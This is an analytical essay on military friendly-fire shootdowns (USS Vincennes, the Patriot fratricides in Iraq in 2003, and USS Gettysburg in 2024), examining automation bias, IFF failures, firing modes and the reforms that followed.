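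Carlson had perhaps a minute to object. Vincennes had just taken tactical control of his ship, and he would have been contradicting a superior in the middle of a battle. Still, a one-sentence message that the contact was climbing might have been enough, because it would have reached the air adviser on Vincennes, who handled the command radio circuit and had the correct altitude in front of him. We can't know whether he would have checked it, but he would have had a reason to doubt his own crew.

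### What USS Stark taught the Navy to fear

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet approached the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. When the jet was 43 miles away, a radar operator asked for permission to warn it. The officer in charge told him to wait, because the jet might change course. The jet fired one Exocet missile at about 22 miles and another at 15. Stark broadcast its first warning only after both launches, when the jet was about 12 miles away. The missiles killed 37 sailors.

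The attack showed every captain in the Gulf the danger of wrongly holding fire. The Navy removed Stark's captain from command, and new rules of engagement made clear that ships did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first. The rules still required ships to positively identify an aircraft before firing on it, unless it showed hostile intent. On Vincennes, the reported descent, the rising speed and the silence all counted as signs of hostile intent, so the crew could fire without establishing what the aircraft was.

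The more a captain fears the consequences of holding fire, the less likely an attack has to be before firing seems justified. A captain who thinks wrongly holding fire would be three times as bad as wrongly firing should fire whenever the chance of an attack is above one in four. Rogers also had specific reasons to expect an attack. Iranian fighters had taken part in a battle with American ships in April, and there had been intelligence reports of pilots training for suicide missions.

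But a low threshold makes it more important to get the probability right. The crew treated several weak signs as strong ones, and some signs, such as the reported descent and turn toward Montgomery, were false. The attack on Stark helps explain why Rogers was willing to fire on uncertain evidence, but not why the evidence that reached him was wrong.

Fogarty found no negligence, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. A memo attached to Fogarty's report withdrew one person's administrative censure. Captains could see that the Navy had excused an officer for shooting too soon after punishing another for waiting too long. Crowe blamed Iran above all, for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it, although the report also records that Vincennes entered Iranian waters during the fight.

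### Was it automation bias?

Automation bias is a poor explanation for the Vincennes shootdown, because the crew fired despite contrary data from Aegis. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on that data. The air adviser trusted his colleagues, and Rogers trusted the air adviser.

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, which reported the leaked findings much as its title suggests, understates the equipment's role. Aegis measured the aircraft correctly, but the IFF console made it easy to attribute one aircraft's reply to another. The system also changed a track number without alerting anyone, and operators had to work out for themselves whether a contact was climbing. The false F-14 identification comes closest to automation bias, since the supervisor accepted a reading on his console without checking its source. But he could have compared it with the main Aegis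 record, which held only the correct Mode III code.

Carlson's silence is a closer match. He had sound evidence from his own equipment but discounted it, partly because Vincennes had a better system, Aegis. He never saw the Aegis display and assumed it supported Vincennes, when it supported him. He was also deferring to another captain, so this is not a pure case, but the reputation of Aegis seems to have made his correct judgment feel less worth mentioning.

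### What TADMUS found and changed

Fogarty and Crist recommended research on how stress affects the crews of modern warships, and in October 1988 psychologists testified to a House panel about the shootdown. In 1990 the Navy began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) program. Its researchers interviewed officers about real incidents and gave crews simulated air-defense problems in which they had to judge ambiguous contacts quickly.

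Researchers found that experienced officers seldom compared several possible actions. An officer usually recognized a situation as a familiar type and did what that type called for. If the facts did not fit, the officer tried to build a story that would explain them. This is fast and usually works, but an officer who is good at building such stories can explain away almost any fact, which is how scenario fulfillment would happen. The researchers therefore tried to make officers question their stories rather than weigh every option. One training course taught them to look for evidence that conflicted with their story and to ask what they would have to assume to keep believing it. Officers who took the course noticed more of the conflicting evidence in later exercises.

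The program also built an experimental display to address the altitude problem. It plotted a contact's recent history, so crews could see whether it was climbing, and listed the evidence for and against treating it as a threat. In simulations, crews using the display asked one another fewer questions about the situation. They also took more of the defensive actions that real threats required, which suggests that the display did not simply make them hesitate.

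In other experiments, teams performed better under stress when they had learned to pass on important information before anyone asked for it, and when their leaders gave regular short summaries of the situation. These summaries give everyone a chance to notice the leader's mistakes. The Navy adopted a related method, team dimensional training, in which a crew reviews its exercise afterwards and discusses whether people shared what they knew and corrected one another's mistakes.

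## Why did Patriot crews shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

In Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot crews believed their system's false reports of two incoming enemy missiles, whereas the USS Vincennes crew fifteen years earlier had misread correct data. Patriot interceptors destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The Tornado's IFF (identification friend or foe) had failed, and the crew that fired had almost no other information about the aircraft. In the F/A-18 case, the officer whose order released the interceptors apparently meant only to get ready to fire.

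### An automatic mode built for nuclear war

Two soldiers in a control van operate a Patriot battery. In semi-automatic mode they are in the loop, because the system fires only after an operator approves. In automatic mode they are on the loop, because the system fires at any track that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it.

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley, the Army psychologist, that the automatic mode's firing logic had been adapted from Safeguard, a system the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles. Hawley thinks a high level of automation suited Safeguard. It was designed to intercept warheads at the edge of space in the first minutes of a nuclear war, when there would be little to confuse with a warhead and holding fire could mean losing a city. Patriot works much lower, in a sky that may be full of friendly aircraft. Hawley calls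 its firing rules "brittle," meaning that they handle unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably. The automatic mode also gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But from 1988 it upgraded the system to hit ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. Crews switched to automatic in the 1991 Gulf War to fire at Iraqi Scud missiles. There were stories of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no accident, and Hawley writes that the Army came home "very full of itself." In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the dangers of automated air defense, but it had no effect. The Army later gave Patriot operators less training and staffed its crews with less experienced people.

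### 41,000 friendly flights and nine missiles

Patriot's job in the 2003 invasion was to shoot down ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, but batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. About 60 Patriot units took part. In 30 days they engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

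No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon director of operational testing, asked, "Why were the Patriots even shooting at aircraft?" The crews thought they were shooting at missiles, so knowing that every aircraft in the sky was friendly did not protect the pilots.

With so many friendly flights and so few real missiles, even a very accurate system's missile reports would often have been wrong. If Patriot had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, making nearly a third of its reports false.

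Its actual performance was much worse. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004), a Texas television journalist who traveled with a Patriot battalion, reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If there were 200, a missile symbol on the screen had about a 4 percent chance of being real before anyone checked it. Nearly all of the false tracks passed without a launch, so either they vanished or the crews dismissed them.

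The Army had warnings before the invasion. Riggs was in the battalion's operations center in Kuwait while soldiers watched what looked like an incoming missile. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, yelled at them not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. A Patriot battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but an internal Army report that Riggs quotes says nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practice recognizing them.

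The crews also had good reason to fear holding fire against a real missile. Intelligence officers expected Iraq to fire missiles with chemical warheads. On 20 March a Patriot battery shot down the first Iraqi missile of the war over Kuwait, and Army commanders credited the battery with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. A soldier in the control van later told Riggs's team that he had wondered at first whether that missile was real.

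### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait, at 2:48 a.m. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, got no reply and launched. The interceptor killed both airmen instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the British inquiry, lists eight contributory factors, five of them concerning Patriot.

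Patriot classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and its failure to answer IFF queries. The Army had programmed the system to recognize anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a jet descending toward its own base. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

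A working IFF would have prevented the shootdown. The ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF, called Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The airmen did not know their IFF was broken, so they could not use the procedure for returning with a broken one.

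Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board thought this made the accident more likely, although the codes would have helped only if the Tornado's fault had left Mode 1 working.

The crew could not easily ask anyone else because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery reached its headquarters by radio through a neighboring battery. The board thought the soldiers would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

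According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of how the Army handled the human side of the system, puts it at less than ten seconds. The British figure is probably better, because it comes from an inquiry that examined only this accident and had the Tornado's data recorder and the witness statements. Hawley gives his figure in passing, in a remark about ballistic missiles. But he had access to the Army's classified findings, and the two figures may measure different things, such as the time since the track appeared and the time since Patriot labeled it a threat.

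It is also unclear whether the crew had to approve a launch (in the loop) or could only stop one (on the loop). According to the British summary, the crew launched the interceptor, which suggests that somebody approved the shot. Hawley's later account implies that Patriot units were running in automatic mode at the time, in which case the minute was the time the crew had to stop a launch.

If the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have survived, because its path would have changed as it continued its approach and Patriot would probably have stopped classifying it as a missile. But if it had been a missile, waiting could have killed the soldiers. Their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats rather than Iraqi weapons or false alarms.

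The American investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined. The press service's summary attributes the shootdown to the aircraft's IFF and mentions none of the problems on the Patriot side. The British account is more convincing because IFF failure is an ordinary fault, and it led to two deaths only because the battery treated a descending aircraft that sent no IFF reply as a missile.

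### The F-16

A day or two later, depending on the account, a Patriot radar near Najaf locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired a missile that destroyed the radar but hurt nobody. The Air Force said the pilot didn't know the radar was American.

Trench Art, drawing on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, reports that many allied pilots thought Patriot was more dangerous to them than any Iraqi missile. When Patriot radars locked on to their aircraft, other pilots had maneuvered hard and made frantic calls to airborne controllers to get the battery to break its lock. Calling was slower than firing a missile at the radar, but a controller might know whose radar it was. Some pilots had little sympathy for the battery, and one said, "That's one radar they can't target us with any more."

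This was also fratricide, but here an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery, which did not fire. The F-16 used an anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon the crew in Kuwait had feared.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a "second look" before Patriot fired at anything. Hawley writes that they left the batteries in automatic mode and put the launchers on standby, instead of switching to semi-automatic mode. Patriot could still track a target and select it for engagement, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

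| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Nothing fires | Nothing fires until an operator approves |
| Automatic | Nothing fires | Patriot fires unless an operator stops it |

The two modes had the same effect until somebody switched the launchers from standby to ready, most likely because a missile seemed to be coming.

It is as if the museum had shut the main water valve so that a false alarm couldn't soak the paintings, but left the smoke detector connected to the sprinklers. If a guard opened the valve during an alarm, just to have water available, the sprinklers would soak the paintings at once.

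The Army investigated what happened on 2 April, but Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working. The sequence below draws on Hawley's account, what unnamed Army sources told Riggs, and a summary by Central Command, the American headquarters for the war, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

1. Two Navy F/A-18s were heading back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a mission over central Iraq. Lieutenant Nathan White, who was 30, was flying one of them.

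2. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi ballistic missile. The battalion's command post, which coordinated several batteries, labeled the track as a missile too.

3. Echo Battery, nearer the front, detected the same supposed missile. Its screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself. The symbol did not resemble any of the false tracks its soldiers had seen before.

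4. Because both batteries and the command post agreed, everyone became more confident that the missile was real.

5. The tactical director, an officer at the command post, gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready."

6. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Once a launcher was ready, Patriot had a target and a way to fire at it, so it launched two interceptors without any further order.

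7. Soldiers could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The interceptors were already leaving before anyone could check.

8. The screens showed that the missile had been destroyed, and the crews were euphoric. White was dead.

According to Hawley, the tactical director wanted only to prepare for an engagement, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. The same order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode. The commanders had created a human veto, but the officer using it had to remember which mode other crews' batteries were in to know what lifting it would do.

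According to Central Command's summary, the command post instead ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's version is more likely, because Riggs's sources also describe an order to bring the launchers up, which one of them called cocking the gun. An official summary could easily have described that order by its result, the launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation found violations of standard launch procedures, but the summary gave no details of them. The question is not settled, since Riggs also says that another battery received orders to launch that night.

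### A false track and a real aircraft

The accounts also disagree about what the radars had detected. Central Command says the batteries detected White's aircraft and mistook it for a missile. Hawley says there was nothing where the missile was supposed to be, that electromagnetic interference between radars had produced the track, and that White was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time." The interceptor was a PAC-3, which uses its own small radar to find its target in the last part of its flight and destroys it by collision. In Hawley's account, it was launched at a missile that did not exist and found White's F/A-18 instead.

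*Machine Failing* describes how both versions could be partly right. When several Patriot radars positioned close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could combine to produce a false ballistic missile track. If that happened here, White's aircraft helped create the false track, so it was less of a coincidence that the interceptor hit the aircraft.

Having several radars tracking one aircraft may have caused the error over Karbala. If so, the second battery's report was almost worthless as confirmation. The soldiers thought they had independent evidence, but they probably had the same mistake twice. In October 1979, an American duty officer had discounted a false warning partly because no second radar confirmed it.

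For the same reason, it is uncertain whether checking the speed would have exposed the mistake. It would have if Patriot had labeled a real aircraft's track as a missile, but a false track created by overlapping pulses might also have had a missile's speed.

### Two crews that held fire

Riggs reports two other incidents that better show whether crews could have refused. About 100 miles south of Echo, Alpha Battery was following the second F/A-18 when its symbol changed from unknown to ballistic missile. Alpha's officers had more time because they were farther from the front. They had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the aircraft survived.

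The next day Echo's own screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post, which gave it authority to fire by itself. Its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. Riggs's sources believed the fifteen tracks were friendly aircraft.

*Machine Failing* argues that more experienced operators probably could not have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information. That seems right about the Tornado. But Alpha's and Echo's crews used the same equipment in the same week and correctly refused to fire. Alpha's crew had time to check, and Echo's had just learned how wrong the screen could be. Both stories come from unnamed sources. Echo's officers also took a serious risk, because if one of the fifteen missiles had been real, the soldiers it was aimed at would have had no defense.

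### Did the tactical director deserve a reprimand?

An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the interceptors in flight when, in its view, there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. He adds that in both shootdowns the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and that their commanders had encouraged them to trust the system.

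Hawley has a stronger case than the board. Alpha's officers did avoid the same mistake by looking at the flight data, which supports the board, but they looked before anything had been launched. Within seconds, the tactical director would have had to realize that an order to get ready had fired two missiles, doubt a target that two batteries and the command post had identified, and stop the interceptors. Aborting would also have left Echo Battery undefended against a missile that seemed to be falling on it. The more useful criticism is of whoever decided that standby in automatic mode was a safe way to get a second look.

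Central Command said in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted," so apparently nobody acted on the recommendation. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, did not want anyone punished. He was angrier that nobody had told the pilots that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles.

### Two in eleven, or three in twelve?

Hawley counts eleven Patriot engagements by American units, of which nine were against Iraqi missiles and two, or 18 percent, destroyed friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in twelve engagements, or 25 percent, because it includes the F-16 that fired at a Patriot. Hawley's count is therefore the better measure of how often Patriot fired at the wrong target. He does once loosely call all eleven "ballistic missile engagements," but Patriot had labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile.

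The U.S. Army (2004) emphasized that Patriot had intercepted all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. Patriot also shot down about one in every 20,000 friendly flights. It was very good at hitting what it fired at, but nearly one in five of its engagements was against something it should not have fired at.

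### Why the crews trusted the screen

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center at Fort Bliss, asked how soldiers could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." He worried about what he called their "absolute trust in automation." Hawley's team spent months reading the investigations, interviewing people and watching crews train.

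The team concluded that the crews had shown automation bias, but that the causes went back years. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without finding out whether people could do that job. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the Army did not fully correct this in the software or teach operators about it. Hawley quotes the Army's board, which criticized training based on "rote drills" and called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

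Automation bias explains these shootdowns much better than it explains Vincennes, but it is only part of the explanation. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would surely not have fired if the system had labeled the aircraft friendly. But the crew had nothing better than the screen to go on, and accepting the only information available is a weaker kind of bias than ignoring good evidence against it. In the F/A-18 case, trust in the screen explains why everyone believed the missile was real, but it does not explain the launch if the officer who caused it did not mean to fire.

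The Defense Science Board put more weight on the equipment. It found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and said it was "puzzled" that nobody had found the money and determination to fix it. Coyle said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that tests had revealed communications problems in identifying friendly aircraft as far back as the early 1990s. The board also found that air-defense systems shared information badly, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone." It thought Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to a war in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

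In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding blames the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors set the requirements early, and soldiers tried the product only when it was nearly finished and too expensive to redesign. Hawley, whom Ding interviewed, recalled an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money. This helps explain why known faults persisted for so long, but not the missing Mode 1 codes or the decision to use standby, which were mistakes made during the war.

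### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defense, without specific permission from an Air Force controller for each shot. This gave the veto to someone with a better view of the airspace and made holding fire the default.

Needing permission to fire meant that a ballistic missile could easily land before permission arrived. Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight." Patriot crews launched no more missiles in that phase of the war, and by luck there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. The rule therefore prevented further fratricide without anyone being harmed by a wrong refusal, but this is little evidence of how it would have worked against a determined enemy. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017.

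According to Trench Art, commanders also barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic mode and told pilots to use the unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable. The British inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after takeoff and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure. Either measure could have alerted the Tornado's crew to an IFF failure.

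The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe. Like standby, it prevents automatic launches, but it also requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Getting ready to fire and agreeing to fire are therefore separate acts, so an order like the tactical director's should no longer release a missile.

The Army no longer thought that two people in a van should make these decisions alone, so it also tried a larger coordination center in the battalion's command post, modeled on the combat centers of Aegis cruisers. More people with more information might have recognized the Tornado. But the crew of the Aegis cruiser Vincennes had made its mistakes in such a combat center, and the Army's version would also have to work fast enough to stop a ballistic missile.

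Training proved harder to change. The Defense Science Board had recommended exercises with confusing situations and surprises. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, warned that adding the accidents of 2003 to the exercises would not be enough, because the next accidents would be different. They wanted operators who expected the system to be right most of the time but could recognize when it might be wrong. Hawley has argued that too much suspicion of the system would also be dangerous in an attack by many missiles at once.

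In 2006 the Army tested new software meant to fix many of the problems of 2003. Hawley's team found that the crews had completed their training without reaching the required standard, and that simulated fratricides were still "all-too-frequent." By 2017 trainees were learning to question Patriot's labels, and the Army accepted that the system could be wrong. But courses were not much longer, and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they were fully proficient. Hawley wrote that the same kinds of mistake still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

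## Have later shootdowns followed the same pattern?

Later shootdowns have partly followed the same pattern. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that it had mistaken for a cruise missile. As with the Tornado in 2003, an IFF fault removed the best evidence that the aircraft was friendly. As with USS Vincennes, people nearby had correct information, but the captain still fired. In 2020 an Iranian missile crew also misidentified its target, a Ukrainian airliner, and shot it down without the required approval. Too little is known about two friendly-fire incidents in 2026 to say whether they fit the pattern.

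### A cruiser that barely knew the plan

Gettysburg directed air and missile defense for the ships around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The carrier entered the Red Sea on 14 December to fight the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement that had been firing missiles and drones at ships. Gettysburg joined the carrier four days later.

The two ships had little practice working together. The Navy had planned ten days of group exercises before the deployment but cut them to two because it was short of refueling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Gettysburg sailed with the carrier's group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown.

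On the night of 21 December the carrier's aircraft attacked Houthi targets for the first time. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's study of the Navy's investigation, reports that the aviators could not recall anyone from the air-defense staff of the cruiser Gettysburg attending the strike briefing. The cruiser's crew had a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defending fighters.

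The Houthis struck back sooner than the Americans expected. The carrier's group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, an official told the defense news site TWZ (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*). Commanders reassigned some of the returning strike aircraft to hunt for more. The change surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to object, according to Air Force Times. Later that night his crew came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed, but two fighter patrols, some tankers and a radar plane were still in the air.

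### Faults that the new watch did not know about

Three systems should have shown the cruiser's crew which aircraft were friendly: Mode 5, the current encrypted form of IFF; Link 16, a radio network on which each aircraft automatically broadcasts its position and identity; and the Cooperative Engagement Capability, which combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. Shukla writes that Gettysburg had known problems with all three.

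The ship's logbook recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 faults a day in the week before the shootdown. In the last five hours the IFF failed five times, and the crew reset it each time without telling the carrier, although standing orders required every ship to have a fully working IFF. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the faults included the screen showing old replies or no Mode 5 replies at all. Link 16 had also been out for about three hours that evening.

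As the last jets returned, a new team was taking over in the combat information center. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. Gettysburg had also reduced its radar coverage so a helicopter could land safely, and the radar plane overhead was having radar trouble. Two F/A-18s appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown," and the team took them for cruise missiles.

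The investigation blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. That belief made an unanswered IFF query seem like stronger evidence of a missile than it was. Suppose the captain saw a 20 percent chance that the contact was a missile before sending a query. If friendly jets fail to answer only one time in a hundred, silence raises that chance to 96 percent. If unreliable equipment makes them fail to answer one time in three, silence raises it to only 43 percent.

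A captain might still fire at 43 percent, because a cruise missile could kill far more people than the two in a fighter. But he would have a much stronger reason to ask the carrier whether it had aircraft nearby. The carrier's landing controllers knew that it did, because the first jet had already checked in with them.

### From contact to launch in about two minutes

Shukla and Air Force Times give the following times, converted here from Greenwich to local time. The two sources differ by up to a minute on the time of the first launch.

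| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:51 a.m. | The last of the strike aircraft lands on the carrier |
| 2:23 | Gettysburg detects two contacts |
| 2:24 | The cruiser announces by radio that it is engaging one of them with missiles |
| 2:25 | It fires the first missile, and the carrier group's lawyer notices friendly symbols on a track labeled as a cruise missile |
| About 40 seconds later | It fires a second missile, at the other jet |
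| Almost 2:30 | The officer running the battle for the admiral has still not ordered the cruiser to stop |

The first jet was a tanker that had just refueled the second. It was at 2,000 feet and 300 knots, about to land, with its electronic warfare equipment off. The pilot and weapon systems officer saw the launch and assumed the cruiser was shooting at a drone. Then the missile turned toward them, and they ejected just before it hit. Rescuers recovered both. The second jet was five nautical miles behind. Its crew saw the explosion and then another launch, and the pilot lit the afterburners. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them and exploded in the water.

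None of the published accounts suggests that Aegis fired by itself. According to Shukla, three people were involved in the decision to fire: Hodges, his tactical action officer, and the officer in charge of anti-aircraft defense. Hodges made the decision, and the crew described it as self-defense. If he had waited, the first jet would have landed within minutes.

Hodges was therefore in the loop, but the admiral's staff on the carrier was only on the loop. The carrier's group used "command by negation," so the radio announcement from Gettysburg needed no answer, and the staff's silence counted as approval. Captain Rogers had also used command by negation on Vincennes, but he made an exception for missiles, and he asked the task force commander for permission to fire.

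Shukla argues that this method suits a force whose systems all work and whose commanders can see the whole battle. He thinks the carrier's group needed tighter control because IFF and Link 16 had known faults. The faults should at least have changed the default, but Gettysburg had not reported them, so the staff could not have known to change it.

### Five minutes without an order to stop

Soon after the first launch, someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet," but Air Force Times reports that by the time commanders realized what was happening, it was too late to prevent the disaster. TWZ writes that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

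The battle watch captain, who ran the battle on the admiral's behalf, did not order the cruiser to hold or cease fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Most of that delay made no difference to the launches, because both missiles had left within the first minute or so. To keep the second crew from being fired on, the staff would have had to recognize the mistake and get an order through in about 40 seconds. The investigation nevertheless found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

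That standard seems harsh for the 40 seconds alone, but the staff had also heard the cruiser announce the first shot, and people on the staff's own ship were bringing that jet in to land. Even after the cruiser had fired both missiles, the continued silence left any other aircraft in the area at risk.

### What "forceful backup" means

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" as one cause. Forceful backup means that everyone on watch must speak up when a colleague or commander seems to be wrong, and keep pressing until someone deals with it. The crews had trained in it, and the Navy had certified them. The investigation found that people across the carrier's group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident."

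The Navy redacted much of the report, so it is hard to tell what each person knew. The most detailed account comes from Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers. In early 2025, months before the Navy published its findings, he described what unnamed insiders had told him in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*:

- An operator on Gettysburg received a correct Mode 5 reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage. When the radar detected the jet again, somebody labeled it an incoming missile, and the operator did not object.

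- Another operator recognized the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking. The report got stuck in the computer system.

- A woman on the carrier said on the air-defense radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but she was not persistent or forceful enough for anyone to act on it.

These claims are unconfirmed, but the investigation supports the general picture. It found that "multiple data points" showed the jets were friendly and that the crew failed to voice concerns, and it confirmed that radar coverage was reduced. Eyer was less reliable on other points. He repeated a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16, whereas Shukla writes that the defending fighters and the strike aircraft all took off with working links. Shukla's account does not establish whether the tanker's link was still working more than five hours later.

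If Eyer's sources are right, three people had evidence that should have stopped the shot, and at least two of them tried to pass it on. An officer on Vincennes had also spoken up without getting a real answer. Both crews needed a way to make sure someone answered an objection before anyone fired. Telling sailors to be more forceful would help less when the computer fails to deliver their report.

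The pilots of a helicopter approaching Gettysburg's deck also had no warning that the cruiser was about to fire. The flash of the first launch dazzled them through their night-vision goggles, and the ship fired the second missile while the helicopter was still close by.

### Why did the third aircraft survive?

The published record does not explain why Gettysburg did not fire on a third aircraft. Air Force Times says that the cruiser targeted a third F/A-18, while Task & Purpose says only that it tracked a third friendly aircraft. The difference matters because a cruiser tracks everything its radar can detect, and most tracks never come close to being targets.

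If the crew had targeted the third aircraft and someone then stopped the shot, that would be the night's one successful refusal and its most useful lesson. Somebody on the cruiser might have heard the call to stop shooting, or the IFF might have started working again. The third aircraft might also have been too far away, or flying in a way that did not look like an attack.

The accounts also disagree about why the second missile missed. Fox News reported in December 2024 that the Navy was investigating whether the cruiser had switched off the missile's guidance, and The Washington Times later wrote that the missile deactivated before impact. Shukla credits the pilot's maneuvers. If the crew did switch off the guidance, someone aboard vetoed the shot within seconds of launch, without an order from the carrier. The missile's failure to explode near the jet fits this explanation, but it could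 also have missed for other reasons.

### Was it automation bias?

Automation bias explains Gettysburg better than it explains Vincennes. Investigators criticized the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). The crew mainly made an error of omission. The IFF failed to identify the jets as friendly, and the operators treated the missing identification as evidence about the jets when the equipment was at fault. If the screen had labeled the jets friendly, the captain would almost certainly have held fire.

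The label on the screen was "unknown," which was accurate but incomplete. People concluded that the contacts were missiles because they had been under attack for hours, they thought all their own aircraft had landed, and two objects were coming in low toward the ships. The Patriot crews of 2003 had a harder problem because their system had classified the aircraft as missiles.

The equipment also deserves much of the blame. Eyer wrote that Aegis automatically sends an IFF query before any missile launch and will not fire at an aircraft that gives a correct Mode 5 reply. This automatic veto failed without anyone on watch realizing it. He also wrote that the Navy had delivered the ship's software with serious faults, including one that delayed Mode 5 messages, and had not told the crew about them.

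A senior officer later partly confirmed this, telling reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The Aviationist says no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown, but the investigation listed the defective IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances.

The investigation still put most of the blame on Hodges, calling his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent." It also found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. These findings are compatible, since he was responsible for knowing the state of his equipment as well as for the shot. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess how much risk had built up from poor equipment and limited practice.

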